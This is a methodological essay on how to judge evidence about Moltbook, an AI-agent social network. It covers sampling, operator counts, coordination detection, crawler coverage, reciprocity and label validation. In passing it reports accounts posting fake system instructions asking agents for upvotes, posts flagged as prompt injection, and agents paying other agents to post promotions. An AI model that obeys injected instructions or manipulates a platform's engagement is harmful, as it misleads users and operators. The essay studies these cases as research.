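One well-documented case can refute a claim that agents never do something. Alexander found an agent offering other agents $1 in cryptocurrency to review a product and post about it, and at least one seemed to have done the job and been paid. If logs confirmed that no human did the work or sent the payment, the case would refute the claim that agents never hire each other. Alexander was willing to believe it without logs, but they are needed to turn this good lead into proof.

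A case like this can also justify a study. It shows researchers what to look for and gives them a first example for testing their definitions. It doesn't show how common the behavior is, because nobody knows how many agents had the same opportunity and did nothing, and because the case attracted attention by being unusual.

To estimate how common a behavior is, a researcher has to choose posts at random and count how many show it. If 1 in 1,000 posts offered to hire another agent, a random sample of 3,000 would miss them all only 5% of the time, so finding none would suggest that such offers are rarer than that. A collection of 3,000 viral screenshots would not support that inference.

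### Scott Alexander's reading and the sceptics' replies

Alexander read the posts more sympathetically than most commentators, partly because some of them matched the agents' actual work. For example, an agent that reminded an Indonesian family to pray five times a day gave Islamic perspectives on other agents' problems. Its owner had posted on X about its activity on Moltbook. Alexander's other evidence was the test with his own agent, whose comments he found "pretty similar to all the others."

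Platformer cited this test as one reason to believe that bots write much of Moltbook. The test does show that a model can write this way, but it involved only one agent, and the judge was the agent's owner, who knew which comments the agent had written. The agent could also have imitated posts it had just read. A stronger test would run several agents with recorded, neutral prompts, mix their posts with others from the site, and ask readers who don't know the sources to tell them apart. If the readers couldn't, that would show that agents can write such posts, but not that they wrote the famous ones.

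Sceptics object mainly that nobody knows what the operators asked for. Stewart told Field that Moltbook is "not a very clean experiment" because humans can direct their agents with prompts. Dhruv Batra made the same point to Kahn. The investor Balaji Srinivasan, quoted in The Hans India, went further and called the site "just humans talking to each other through their AIs". That describes dictated posts well, but not those that a heartbeat triggers while the operator is asleep. Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, a newsletter critical of AI marketing, argued that "everything about Moltbook is hype" because one human can register many agents and humans can pose as them. Those facts make the headline numbers and any single post unreliable, but they don't establish how much the agents wrote.

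For his second essay, Alexander searched X for people who had revealed their agents' prompts. He found three, plus an agent that posted about its prompt instead of following it. Most of the prompts amounted to "be crazy" or "go viral". He noted that four cases is a small sample, and that people with more controlling prompts may be less willing to share them.

He also proposed asking whether posts have real causes and effects, which avoids the argument over whether agents mean what they post or are only playing a role. If an agent complains that it hates its work on a cryptocurrency site, is it really working on one, and would it choose a different project the next day if its owner let it? If a religion forbids using tools on the Sabbath, do its members stop using them in their ordinary work? A researcher can check these things without deciding whether agents have feelings. Kahn, who thinks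 the agents are imitating science fiction, accepts part of this reasoning. He writes that the difference between plotting and imitating plotting may matter little when the software can act on people's computers.

Alexander's verdict after the first weekend, by his own test, was "not too real yet". Agents founded religions, movements and projects, but most of these attracted nobody else. One agent had called a strike for 1 March and two others had joined, and Alexander said the strike would move him towards a different view if it went ahead.

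He attributed the abandoned projects to the limits of Claude Opus 4.5, which succeeded half the time on software tasks that take a person about four hours. He expected this to change, writing on Astral Codex Ten that the length of programming tasks AI systems could manage was doubling every five months. At that rate, four hours in February would become 16 by December. An observation from February that agents cannot sustain a project is therefore weak evidence about agents today.

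When Alexander judges individual posts, he treats competence as a sign of human involvement. He accepted some replies to spammers as the work of agents because they were vague and ineffective, and suspected a human behind a more targeted one. He rejected Waldemar's story partly because no other OpenClaw agent had shown so much intelligence and initiative. Anyone who attributes every capable post to a human will conclude that agents are incapable, whatever the agents do. The log from Waldemar's agent would be better evidence than the quality of its comments.

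## Counting independent agents and operators

A claim about how common a behaviour is on Moltbook is usually based on a count of accounts. An account may belong to an agent that posts daily, to one that its owner abandoned within an hour, or to a script that registered thousands of others. A reader needs to know what kind of account a total includes, and how many people ran those accounts, before relying on it.

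### Registered, claimed, posting and active accounts

| What the total counts | Figure | Date (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Registered accounts | 1.5 million | 31 January |
| Registered accounts | 2,895,874 | 6 June |
| Claimed accounts | 206,839 | 6 June |
| Accounts that had ever posted | 175,886 | 14 April |
| Accounts active on one day, at the peak | over 15,000 | early February |
| Owners | about 17,000 | 31 January |

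The number of registered accounts is the largest count and the least informative about activity, because it includes unused accounts. By 6 June, owners had claimed only 7% of registered accounts.

Counting only claimed accounts would leave out many participants. In *Topological collapse of higher-order interactions bottlenecks collective intelligence in AI agent societies*, Lu, Meng and colleagues (2026) found a verified X identifier for 52,723 of the 149,574 agents whose profiles they had, or 35.2%. They treat the identifiers as a sign of "substantial human presence" and contrast the accounts that have them with "fully autonomous subsets". But an identifier shows only that an operator completed the claiming procedure, and a person can direct an unclaimed account just as closely.

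The total of 175,886 posting accounts comes from *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (Gautam, Olstad and colleagues, 2026), which used software that polled Moltbook's API for new posts every two minutes. Of these accounts, 28.5% posted once and about 126,000 posted more than once. Such totals also depend on what counts as activity. By mid-February, 10a Labs had found 39,500 accounts behind 228,684 posts, while Li had found 55,932 accounts in a collection with 226,938 posts. Li's collection also contained comments, so his total probably includes accounts that commented but never posted.

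None of these figures shows how many agents are still running. Zerhoudi and colleagues examined 53,809 accounts that had posted or commented at least five times and found that 92.7% had stopped by the end of their 40-day collection on 9 March. They classed an account as stopped if it had done nothing for more than two days. An agent that posts once a week would often be classed as stopped, so the figure overstates permanent departures.

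Li followed 629 accounts that had posted on a regular schedule up to 5 February, and 474 of them (75%) posted nothing in the next five days. In *Turning Moltbook Into a Global Botnet Map*, Zenity Labs counted over 1,000 responding agent installations in under a week, so at least that many agents were live.

### How many people own the accounts

Wiz found 17,000 owners in the exposed database, with an average of 88 registered agents each. It concluded that the network was "largely humans operating fleets of bots" (quoted in Fortune, 2 February 2026).

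The average of 88 agents per owner may not describe a typical owner, because a single person with a script could have registered most of the agents. Wiz did not publish how the agents were divided among owners. Many of the 1.5 million may have had no recorded owner, since most registered accounts stay unclaimed.

The ratio looks very different among accounts that take part in discussions. *MoltGraph* (Mukherjee, Akcora and Kantarcioglu, 2026), a dataset covering Moltbook's first 30 days, recorded 11,874 agents and 9,019 X handles. One handle, mattprd, had 2,328 agents, and no other had more than four. Excluding mattprd leaves 9,546 agents and 9,018 handles, or about 1.06 agents per handle. The dataset covers only part of the site, but it suggests that large fleets were much more common among registrations than among active accounts.

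The data list 2,328 accounts under mattprd, Schlicht's handle. Mukherjee and colleagues explain that he created many agents to maintain and test the site. But the ten agents whose posts drew the most discussion are all listed under his handle, and one of them, eudaemon_0, doesn't look like a maintenance account because it campaigned for a messaging app that its own human had built. The site may instead have returned Schlicht's handle whenever an agent's real owner was missing. Anyone using this data should check for that before treating these accounts as one operator.

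The number of X handles can also differ from the number of people. One person can claim agents from several X accounts, which inflates the count. Of the 18,651 owner accounts that Li examined, 1,247 had a handle made of five letters and eight digits, a pattern typical of automatic account creation. The count also leaves out people who operate only unclaimed agents. The figure of 17,000 could therefore be higher or lower than the number of people involved.

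A high ratio of agents to operators also isn't evidence that people wrote the posts. An operator can let 88 agents post on their own as easily as one, and someone with a single agent can dictate everything it publishes.

### Why accounts are not independent witnesses

When 88 agents describe the same event, their accounts can be weaker evidence than those of 88 strangers, who could each have been mistaken in a different way. If the agents have one operator, they may all be repeating a line from the same persona file. Even agents with different operators share influences, chiefly the same few models and Moltbook's instruction files.

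Survey statisticians have a similar problem when they interview whole households, because people who live together tend to give similar answers. They work out an effective number, meaning how many equal and independent sources would carry the same information as the people they interviewed. For n accounts in groups of m, the effective number is:

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Rho (ρ) is the correlation between two accounts in the same group. It is 0 if they are no more alike than accounts from different groups, and 1 if they always behave identically.

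The formula comes from the variance of an average. If individual accounts have variance σ², the average of n independent accounts has variance σ²/n. When each account has correlation ρ with the m − 1 others in its group, the variance of the average grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Dividing n by that factor gives the number of independent accounts whose average would have the same variance.

With an assumed correlation of 0.5, 1.5 million accounts in groups of 88 are equivalent to 1,500,000 / (1 + 87 × 0.5) = 1,500,000 / 44.5, or about 34,000 independent sources. A correlation of 0.1 would give about 155,000. A correlation of 1 would give about 17,000, because each owner's accounts would then count as one source.

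These results assume groups of equal size, and unequal groups reduce the effective number further. Suppose one script registered half of the 1.5 million accounts and the other half belonged to small groups. With the same correlation of 0.5, the effective number would be about 8, because one operator would heavily influence any average over all the accounts.

The right value of ρ depends on the behaviour being studied. Accounts that share an operator may use identical slogans but discuss unrelated subjects, so ρ can be near 1 for slogans and near 0 for subject matter. A researcher can estimate ρ by testing whether accounts with the same owner resemble each other more than accounts with different owners do. The archive that Gautam and colleagues published includes owners' X handles, which makes this test possible for claimed accounts. They withheld the list of which agents follow which because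 it could reveal groups that share an operator.

For influences common to the whole site, the formula treats all accounts as one group, and the effective number stays below 1/ρ however many accounts there are. If shared models and instruction files produced a correlation (ρ) of only 0.01, Moltbook would provide fewer than 100 independent sources on how AI agents behave in general. This limit doesn't matter for a claim about Moltbook alone, because the shared instructions are part of what happened there.

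### Four accounts that wrote a third of the comments

When a few accounts write much of the content, the effective number of agents is smaller than the number of accounts, even if the accounts are independent. Of the 405,707 comments Li collected up to 5 February, four accounts wrote 32.4%: EnronEnjoyer (11.4%), WinWard (9.9%), MilkMan (7.6%) and SlimeZone (3.5%). Of these four accounts' comments with a readable timestamp, 99.8% were posted on 5 February. Li had only some of the site's comments, so the four accounts' share of all comments may have been different.

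The effective number of commenters is 1 divided by the sum of their squared shares. Ten accounts with 10% each give 1 / (10 × 0.1²) = 10. For the four accounts, the squared shares are 0.0130, 0.0098, 0.0058 and 0.0012, which add up to 0.0298. Including the other commenters can only increase that sum, so the effective number is at most 1 / 0.0298, or about 34. If one operator ran all four, their combined share of 0.324 would have a square of 0.105, and the maximum would drop to about 10.

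An average over all these comments, such as their typical length or mood, therefore carries no more information than comments from 34 equally active accounts. A researcher can reduce the problem by averaging within each account first, then across accounts. It also helps to repeat the analysis without the busiest accounts, as Li did for his results on how agents form connections, where he found almost no change.

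His case for a single operator rests mainly on timing. In 877 cases, at least two of the four accounts commented on the same post, with a median gap of 12 seconds between their comments. Three-quarters of the gaps were under a minute. He argues that independent agents would not coordinate this closely by chance. But the accounts mostly commented on new posts with few votes, and separate scripts watching the same feed could also comment within seconds of each other. All four nearly stopped after 5 February, which could mean that one person switched off a script or that Moltbook blocked them.

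The comments' text gives some evidence against a single operator. Li scored how similar comments were, with higher scores meaning closer content. Pairs of comments by the same account averaged 0.157 for these four accounts and 0.258 for 200 randomly chosen accounts. A person pasting one template into every thread would have produced much more similar comments. He concludes that either several operators or one bot farm using deliberately varied prompts ran the accounts.

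Another of his measurements makes the second explanation more plausible. Comments from different accounts among the four had an average similarity of 0.160, almost the same as comments from a single account. Four people with their own persona files would probably have given each account a recognisable style, whereas one operator using a language model to vary the text would not need to. Common control is likely but unproven, so a careful report would give both maximums, 34 and 10.

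10a Labs found a clearer case on 31 January, when the accounts Hackerclaw and thehackerman published 7,179 posts, including 4,999 in one minute. Both accounts posted the slogan "Karma for Karma" and the same fake system instructions asking agents for upvotes and follows. 10a Labs concluded from the matching text, timing and names that one operator probably controlled both. If Moltbook received about 43,000 posts that day, the two accounts published about a sixth of them.

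### Finding accounts that act together

On human platforms, researchers call multiple accounts with one controller sockpuppets. *Detecting Sockpuppetry on Wikipedia Using Meta-Learning* (2025) defines a sockpuppet as any account whose user runs at least one other during the same period, whether or not the user intends to deceive anyone. This definition is useful for Moltbook, where many people openly run several agents. It excludes accounts created to replace banned ones, but a researcher counting operators should group those with the accounts they replace.

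Identical text is the easiest sign to look for. Zhang and colleagues found 4,300 texts that appeared under more than one agent's name, with 20,211 copies in all. Gautam and colleagues mark 14.3% of posts as exact duplicates, but they compare titles only within each account, so their figure doesn't measure cooperation between accounts.

Names can reveal accounts that someone registered in bulk. Zhang and colleagues searched for names that differ only in a number at the end and found 301 groups. The largest had 141 accounts named coalition_node_ plus a number. Li also removed common endings such as "bot" and "ai" before comparing names. His rule put 31% of 22,020 accounts into groups, but one group was 125 accounts based on "Gpt", a name that strangers could easily have chosen independently.

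To compare timing, Zhang and colleagues divided the day into ten-minute windows. For each pair of accounts, they divided the number of windows in which both were active by the number in which at least one was. The result was above 0.5 for 160 pairs. The closest match was between VoiceOfContext and FaithfulWitness, which were both active in 61 of the 64 windows in which either was active, giving 0.953.

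Mukherjee and colleagues look for shared targets instead. They record a coordination episode when at least five agents comment on or upvote the same item within ten minutes. They then link the agents that took part, with stronger links between agents that share more episodes. They found 5,479 episodes on posts, lasting four minutes on average. The total ranged from 2,058 to 7,485 when they varied the minimum from three to seven agents and used five- or ten-minute windows, so a count of episodes is hard to interpret without knowing the thresholds.

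They also report that coordinated posts had 506% more early engagement than similar posts without coordination. Part of that difference follows from the definition, since a post counts as coordinated only if several agents engage with it in quick succession. The figure therefore can't show how much coordination increased a post's popularity.

### Why these methods raise false alarms

Unrelated agents often act at the same time because their heartbeats send them to the same list of new posts. Suppose 15,000 independent agents each check that list every 30 minutes, at evenly spread times, so that 5,000 see it in any ten minutes. If each has a 1 in 500 chance of commenting on a given post, the post will receive ten comments on average in those ten minutes, and the chance of at least five is 97%. This activity would almost certainly count as a coordination episode even if every agent had a different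 operator.

Mukherjee and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary group activity can look like coordination in their data. They treat coordination as a reason for human review, not as proof of intent. Their labels for suspicious accounts combine bursts of activity with Moltbook's own spam flags, and they warn that these labels are not ground truth. High activity alone can also make two accounts look like partners. Subtext and cybercentry, the pair that appeared together on the most posts, were the two busiest accounts in the dataset.

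Timing comparisons have a similar weakness. Two unrelated agents that each visit and post every 30 minutes have a one in three chance of posting in the same ten-minute window, and they would then match almost perfectly for as long as both kept running. Most agents post less often than that, but on a large site some pairs will still match by chance. Ten thousand accounts form about 50 million pairs, so a match with odds of one in a million would occur about 50 times.

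Some researchers increase the risk by accepting any one signal as enough. Lu and colleagues flagged 115,232 of 174,458 accounts (66.1%) as coordinated "puppet" accounts for showing at least one of four signals. Nearly all the flagged accounts had posted in bursts or repeated text, and only 27 had posted in step with other accounts. A burst can come from a single agent working through a queue, so it isn't evidence of coordination. Errors also accumulate across signals. If each of four independent signals wrongly flagged 10% of accounts, 34% would have at least one false flag (1 − 0.9⁴).

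Requiring two kinds of evidence is safer, as long as one innocent cause would not produce both. Shared timing and shared targets can both result from the heartbeat, so finding both is weaker evidence than it seems. A rare link or unusual spelling that appears in several accounts is harder to explain that way, although agents sometimes copy each other's posts. A researcher can also estimate the number of coincidences by randomly swapping posting times between accounts and rerunning the test. Any matches in the shuffled data are false alarms, and the real data should contain far more matches.

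Counting accounts may not reveal how many operators run them. Among the malicious posts that 10a Labs found, about 207 promoted a trading-signal scam and came from two accounts, while about 112 contained cryptocurrency scam links and came from 112 accounts. The second scam could have had 112 operators, or one operator who posted once from each account, and the data would be the same. Without evidence about who ran the accounts, it is accurate to say only that there were 112 of them and that the number of operators is unknown.

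## Reading platform-wide statistics

A claim about Moltbook as a whole, such as "most posts get no reply", is based on posts that researchers copied from the site. Each team ran its own program over a different period, and the programs missed different things. The resulting percentages describe what a program saved, which can differ greatly from what happened on the platform.

### The main collections

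For *The Moltbook Files*, Brach, Beltoft and colleagues (2026) copied the first 12 days of activity on Moltbook to study how training on its text changes a language model. For *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity*, Di Ciocco, Díaz Celauro and colleagues (2026) copied six months of activity and compared it with early Reddit. The table lists both collections and five others.

| Collection | Period (2026) | Posts | Comments | Method |
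|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brach and colleagues | 27 January – 7 February | about 232,000 | 2.2 million | Read three public feeds to the end, then opened every post |
| Li | 27 January – 10 February | 226,938 | 447,043 | Requested all posts from the API, but only selected threads after 5 February |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | 27 January – 9 March | 1,312,238 | 6.7 million | Crawled repeatedly, with a second pass over 7,243 busy threads |
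| Lu and colleagues | January – March | 2.36 million | 3.16 million | Used what they call the complete public dataset |
| Gautam and colleagues | 27 January – 14 April | 2,615,098 | 1,213,007 | Requested the 50 newest posts every two minutes |
| Di Ciocco and colleagues | 28 January – 31 July | 3,251,763 | 17,746,686 | Paged backwards from the newest post, then requested each thread |
| De Marzo, Marin and Garcia | 27 January – 6 October | 4,189,979 | 19,617,496 | Checked continuously for new posts, then requested each thread |

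Gautam and colleagues' Observatory Archive has 0.46 comments per post, while Di Ciocco and colleagues report 5.5. The figures differ because the archive's program saved far fewer of the comments that existed, not because accounts became twelve times as talkative between April and July.

### Testing a claim of completeness

Li describes his 226,938 posts as the "complete corpus" of public content up to 10 February, but other collections show that it was incomplete. Brach and colleagues had already saved more posts by 7 February, and they list an early version of De Marzo, Marin and Garcia's crawl with 760,000 posts up to 9 February. The gap affected Li's account of the site's activity. He writes that Moltbook had "largely wound down by February 6", but other teams recorded its largest surge of posts during the following week.

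Those teams disagree about the surge too. Zerhoudi and colleagues found a peak of 148,897 posts a day on 11–12 February, while Gautam and colleagues report 371,085 posts on 9 February. The Observatory Archive also seems to have been larger by 9 March, when Zerhoudi and colleagues stopped collecting with 1.3 million posts. The archive's later days had a median of 20,421 posts, and subtracting 36 days at that rate from its total leaves about 1.9 million.

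If two collections store post identifiers, their overlap can be used to estimate how many posts both missed. Suppose crawl A has 200,000 posts, crawl B has 300,000, and 120,000 are in both. B caught 60% of the posts that A found. If B also caught 60% of the rest, the site had about 500,000 posts. But crawlers tend to miss the same busy hours, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low.

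Incomplete data can also produce a false finding about behaviour. Lu and colleagues report that 93.5% of posts received no replies. Zerhoudi and colleagues report 59.6%, and the counts published by De Marzo, Marin and Garcia work out to 55.9%.

Missing comments could explain most of this difference. In the Observatory Archive, 93.4% of posts have no stored comment, which almost matches the figure from Lu and colleagues. But Moltbook's API also reports a comment count for each post, and by that count only 72.1% of the archive's posts had none. The match shows how easily someone could mistake "no comment saved" for "no comment written", but it does not prove that Lu and colleagues did so, because they have more comments than the archive. The figure matters to their argument because they compare the remaining 6.5% with the much higher participation they calculate collective behaviour would need.

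### How polling loses posts and comments

The Observatory's program polls the site for its 50 newest posts every two minutes, or 720 times a day, so it can save at most 36,000 new posts daily. If 500 posts appear between two requests, the program receives the latest 50 and misses the other 450, which have already moved down the list.

The losses are therefore worst during bursts. When two accounts published 4,999 posts in one minute on 31 January, a single request could have returned only 1% of them. Posts can be lost even when the daily total is low. At 20,421 posts a day, about 28 appear every two minutes on average, so a burst at twice that rate would exceed the limit. A collection made only by polling would under-represent floods of spam and make the site look calmer than it was.

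Gautam and colleagues estimate that their collector caught fewer than 10% of the posts made on 9 February. They also give a figure of 371,085 posts for that day, and it is unclear how the two figures fit together. They describe 371,085 as the platform's volume that day, but also use it in a chart of what the archive contains. If the archive held 371,085 posts from that day and these were under 10% of the total, accounts would have published over 3.7 million posts in a day. Di Ciocco and colleagues found fewer than that in six months, so this reading is wrong.

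The estimate probably comes from dividing the daily limit of 36,000 by 371,085, which gives 9.7% and treats 371,085 as the number of posts on the platform. But the archive's totals suggest that it holds more posts than polling alone could have saved. From 1 March to 14 April, its median day had 20,421 posts and its busiest days about 35,000. Even if every day above the median had reached 35,000, those 45 days would account for only 1.24 million of its 2.6 million posts. The 33 earlier days would have to average about 42,000 each, above the 36,000 limit.

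The collector must have run faster at times or gone back for older posts. So 371,085 is most likely the number of archived posts dated 9 February, which would mean the archive covered much more than 10% of that day's posts. Counting the posts with that date in the published files would settle the question, because under the other reading there would be only about 36,000. On either reading, accounts published at least 371,085 posts that day. This is consistent with the other early crawls, whose totals of 232,000 by 7 February and 760,000 by 9 February differ by 528,000.

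Comments are harder to collect because a program has to request each thread separately and return later for new replies. The Observatory began collecting them on 2 February, six days after its first posts. Of the 728,759 posts listed as having at least one comment, only 23.8% have any comment in the archive. The share of individual comments saved may be lower still, since a thread of fifty comments counts toward the 23.8% even if only one was saved. The archive has less than a fifth as many comments as Zerhoudi and colleagues saved over a shorter period.

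Data on the largest threads may be incomplete because Moltbook's API returns at most 100 comments per request. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia request further pages, but they guarantee complete threads only below 100 comments. The 20,564 posts above that limit make up only 0.49% of all posts but hold about 62% of all comments. The team leaves these posts out when it studies how discussions branch, so those results describe typical threads but not the threads where most comments appear.

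They also remove 33,578 posts that spam accounts had flooded with comments, some with totals suspiciously close to round numbers, such as 505 or 1,005. The rule excludes a post if fewer than half its comments have unique text, or if it has fewer than one distinct commenter per five comments. These posts make up 0.8% of the total but contain about 10 million comments, roughly half of all comments stored. A claim about "the average comment on Moltbook" could change completely depending on whether the researcher applied such a filter.

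Coverage changes over time as well. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia collected nearly all new posts in the launch weeks but only about 85% from June onward. If a chart of their data showed posts falling by 15% in June, the posts their crawler missed could account for the whole drop.

### What missing comments do to reciprocity

Several studies conclude that Moltbook's agents do not really converse, because few of them return each other's comments. To measure this, researchers draw a directed link from account A to account B if A has commented on a post by B. Reciprocity is the share of these links that run in both directions. Each mutual pair contains two links, so with M mutual pairs and L links in total:

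reciprocity = 2M / L

| Source | Mutual pairs | Directed links | 2M / L | Published figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li | 371 | 68,207 | 1.09% | 1.09% |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | 18,855 | 1,151,825 | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| Gautam and colleagues | 1,774 | 127,238 | 2.8% | 5.85% |

The rate Gautam and colleagues publish does not match their counts, so 2.8% is the better figure to use unless they correct the counts.

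Missing comments lower all three results. Suppose a program saves each link with probability q, independently of the others. It keeps qL links on average. It recognises a mutual pair only if it saved both links, which has probability q², so it finds q²M mutual pairs. Measured reciprocity is then:

2q²M / qL = q × (2M / L)

The measured reciprocity is q times the true value. With q at 0.238, a true reciprocity of 20% would appear as 4.8%, and the archive's 2.8% would correspond to a true value of 11.7%.

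That correction is only an illustration, because real gaps are not random and the 23.8% measures posts, not links. One account may comment on another's posts several times, and saving any one of those comments records the link. If each comment has a 23.8% chance of being saved, a link based on three comments has a 56% chance of being recorded (1 − 0.762³).

Other gaps make the bias worse. Measured reciprocity depends on how likely the program is to save the return link when it has already saved the first one. After 5 February, Li mostly collected comments from busy threads. Suppose an obscure agent comments on a popular agent's post, and the popular agent then comments on one of the obscure agent's posts, which has only two replies. Li's program would save the first comment and probably skip the second, so the exchange would look one-sided. Also, 174,282 of the comments Li collected (39%)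 have no author name, so researchers cannot use them to draw links between agents.

The definition leaves out some conversations even when the data are complete. If A comments on B's post and B replies there, the two have had an exchange, but A's link counts as unreturned until B comments on one of A's posts. A low figure therefore shows that accounts seldom comment on each other's posts, though they may still reply to each other.

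Random loss alone is still unlikely to hide a high rate of reciprocity on Moltbook. If the true rate were 20%, Zerhoudi and colleagues would have measured 3.3% only if they had saved about 16% of links. If they had also saved about 16% of comments, about 41 million comments would have existed by 9 March, more than twice as many as De Marzo, Marin and Garcia collected in eight months. Reciprocity was probably higher than 3.3% but still low.

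### Checking an automatic label

No one can read four million posts, so researchers use software to label them. Gautam and colleagues flag a post as crypto-related if its text matches any of eight groups of patterns, and 64.1% of posts do. One pattern is a dollar sign followed by two to ten capital letters, which is how traders write token names. Programmers write $HOME and $PATH the same way, so a post about a shell script can count as a crypto post.

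Tokens were certainly a large subject on the site, since two communities for creating them hold 19.1% of the archive's posts. It is unclear how much of the remaining 45% also concerns cryptocurrency. Zerhoudi and colleagues happen to report the same percentage, 64.1%, for automated token creation in Moltbook's largest community, m/general. Elsewhere in their paper, the crypto share of that community ranges from 15.1% to 55.2% in the periods they compare, so they probably used more than one definition.

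The Observatory measures sentiment by averaging two tools, VADER and TextBlob, that estimate how positive a text is from lists of English words. Their developers tested them on human writing, and Gautam and colleagues warn that nobody has checked their accuracy on text by agents. Words such as "moon" and "explode" could mislead the tools in posts about token prices. The Observatory rates 35.7% of posts as positive, while Brach and colleagues used a trained classifier on posts from the first 12 days and found 19.5%. Some of that difference may be due to the period, but nobody can tell how much without running both methods on the same posts.

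Ratings from a language model still need to be tested. Li had Grok 4.1 Fast rate posts for qualities such as promotion and "naturalness", and he acknowledges that he did not check its reliability against a second rater. His paper is also unclear about which posts the model rated. He writes in the methods section that it rated all 226,938, but in the limitations section that it covered 0% of the extended dataset.

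His averages for naturalness are also inconsistent. On a five-point scale, he reports 4.82 for the first two days, 4.15 for 31 January and 4.33 from 3 February onwards. But he reports only 3.53 for posts that did not follow Moltbook's suggested topics, and those are 97.5% of the total. An overall average cannot be that far below the averages for periods containing most of the posts. The figures probably come from different sets of ratings, so combining them would be misleading.

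Zerhoudi and colleagues measured harmful content by using software to extend human labels. Two experts had labelled 44,376 posts, and the software gave each remaining item the label of the examples it most resembled, even when none was a close match. Of the about 2.5 million labelled posts and comments, 27.6% were labelled toxic, manipulative or malicious. The experts' posts appear to be those that Brach and colleagues list as covering only 27–31 January, so the software may have applied distinctions from the first week to very different content in later weeks. The paper also gives an "agreement" percentage for each label. This is how often a comment received the same label as the post above it, so it does not measure how accurately the software matched human judgement.

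A researcher can validate any of these labels by hand:

1. Write a rule for the label, including what to do with borderline posts.
2. Draw a random sample of posts that the software flagged and another of posts that it did not flag.
3. Have two people label every post without seeing the software's answer or each other's.
4. Measure how well the two people agree, settle their disagreements, and compare the result with the software's labels.

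Suppose the people examine 200 posts that the Observatory flagged as crypto-related and find that 150 (75%) really are. They also find 10 crypto posts (5%) among 200 that it did not flag. The estimated share of crypto posts on the site is then:

0.641 × 0.75 + 0.359 × 0.05 = 0.50

The corrected figure would be 50% instead of 64.1%, give or take about four percentage points. These error rates are invented, but the calculation works for any label. Checking only the flagged posts would leave out the second term, and with it every post the software missed.

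Missed posts matter most for rare behaviour. The Observatory flags 0.35% of posts as prompt injection. If its patterns missed an injection in 0.5% of the unflagged posts, the missed cases would outnumber the flagged ones. A sample of 200 unflagged posts would contain one such case on average and often none, so checking a rare label takes thousands of posts or a better way to find likely misses.

Simple agreement between the two human coders can also mislead. If each marks 5% of posts as injections at random, they will agree on 90.5% of posts by chance, mostly because both answer "no". Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance from the observed agreement, then dividing the result by the largest possible improvement over chance. Coders who agreed on 90% of these posts would have a kappa slightly below zero, meaning that their rule had not improved their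 agreement over chance.

A random sample of posts from Moltbook may contain the same token command dozens of times, and a researcher learns nothing new by checking each copy. Labeling each distinct text once and weighting it by its number of copies is more efficient. The sample should also cover every period in the study, because if the labeling software makes more mistakes in March than in February, those mistakes can look like a change in what agents write about.

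### Comparing agents with people

To judge whether a reciprocity of 3.3% is low, a reader needs to know what people would score on the same measure. Zerhoudi and colleagues compare it with 22% on Twitter, the share of follow relationships that were mutual. But a follow takes one click and lasts until it is cancelled, whereas each comment requires new text. They also cite a range of 30–60% for interactions in human online communities. This is a closer comparison, but those communities may differ in size, period and rules for counting links between users.

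Li writes that reciprocity on Moltbook is 23 times lower than in typical human networks, where he puts it at 20–30%. His sources for that range are a 2007 study of online social networks and a 1992 paper on brain size and group size in primates. Judging by their titles, neither appears to measure comments on a forum. The factor of 23 also depends on whether his collection, which contains 11.6% of the period's comments, gives an undistorted figure for Moltbook.

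The human group chosen for comparison can change a result even when the formula stays the same. Lu and colleagues score how equally members take part in group interactions. Moltbook scores 0.413, Reddit 0.524, and people meeting face to face at a conference 0.691. The researchers use the conference as the human standard when they estimate what Moltbook lacks. Reddit's design is much closer to Moltbook's, and using Reddit instead would reduce the gap in this score from 0.278 to 0.111.

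Some comparisons include no figure for humans. Zerhoudi and colleagues measured the word overlap between comments and the posts above them, and concluded that comments have "no topical connection" to posts. Their measure was Jaccard similarity, which is the number of distinct words two texts share divided by the number of distinct words in the two combined. Their paper gives the average as 0.69% in one place and 3.2% in another.

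Even a relevant reply can score low on this measure. Suppose a post contains 100 different words and a helpful answer contains 25, of which 5 also appear in the post. The similarity is 5/120, or 4.2%. Even if all 25 words came from the post, it would be only 25%. The average for human replies on Reddit would show whether 3.2% is unusual. A researcher could also pair each comment with a random post. If the real pairs shared clearly more words than the random ones, that would show that the comments were responding at least partly to their posts.

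Zerhoudi and colleagues also used software trained on human arguments, and it found no argumentative relation between 64.6% of comments and the posts they appeared under. They acknowledge that nobody knows how well the software works on text written by agents. The result also needs a comparison with ordinary human threads, because a sensible reply such as "Congratulations on the launch" contains no argument.

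A comparison can reverse a conclusion, as an experiment by Brach and colleagues shows. They trained a language model further on Moltbook posts, and its score on one version of TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tempt people to repeat common falsehoods, fell from 36.6% to 18.7%. Training the model on the same amount of Reddit text reduced its score to 21.4%, and with lighter training the Reddit version did worse than the Moltbook one. Most of the drop therefore came from something the two kinds of training had in common. Without the Reddit comparison, the Moltbook result would have looked like evidence that text by agents makes models less truthful.

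Di Ciocco and colleagues made the most careful comparison of Moltbook and Reddit as platforms. They applied the same measures to both sites, using Reddit data from 23 January to 26 July 2008. That period is as long as the one their Moltbook data covers, and it starts when Reddit had just begun to let users create communities. The Reddit sample has 1,079,709 posts and 3,124,758 comments from 121,999 users.

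Researchers compared conversation on Moltbook and Reddit by classifying the pattern of comments in every connected group of three accounts. Groups in which one account comments on two others and gets no response were more common on Moltbook, while groups with mutual exchanges were more common on Reddit. This supports the earlier finding of low reciprocity without relying on a human figure from another kind of network.

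A few busy accounts could still strongly affect this result. An account that comments on 10,000 others, none of whom comment back or interact with each other, creates about 50 million of these one-way groups (10,000 × 9,999 / 2). Repeating the analysis without the busiest accounts would show whether one-way commenting is typical of agents or comes mainly from a few scripts.

The team also compared subject matter by converting post titles and community names into lists of numbers that are closer together when the texts have similar meanings. The average distance between a community's name and its post titles was 0.552 on Moltbook and 0.461 on Reddit, where 0 is the closest possible match. Over the six months, this distance grew on Moltbook and stayed about the same on Reddit.

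These findings are stronger evidence of differences between two websites than of differences between agents and people. Reddit's users in 2008 joined an existing community in a different technological era, as the paper acknowledges. The paper also treats the agents' models and prompts as largely unknown. A closer test would put people and agents on copies of the same site with the same feed and rules.

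### Why heavy-tailed activity cannot settle authorship

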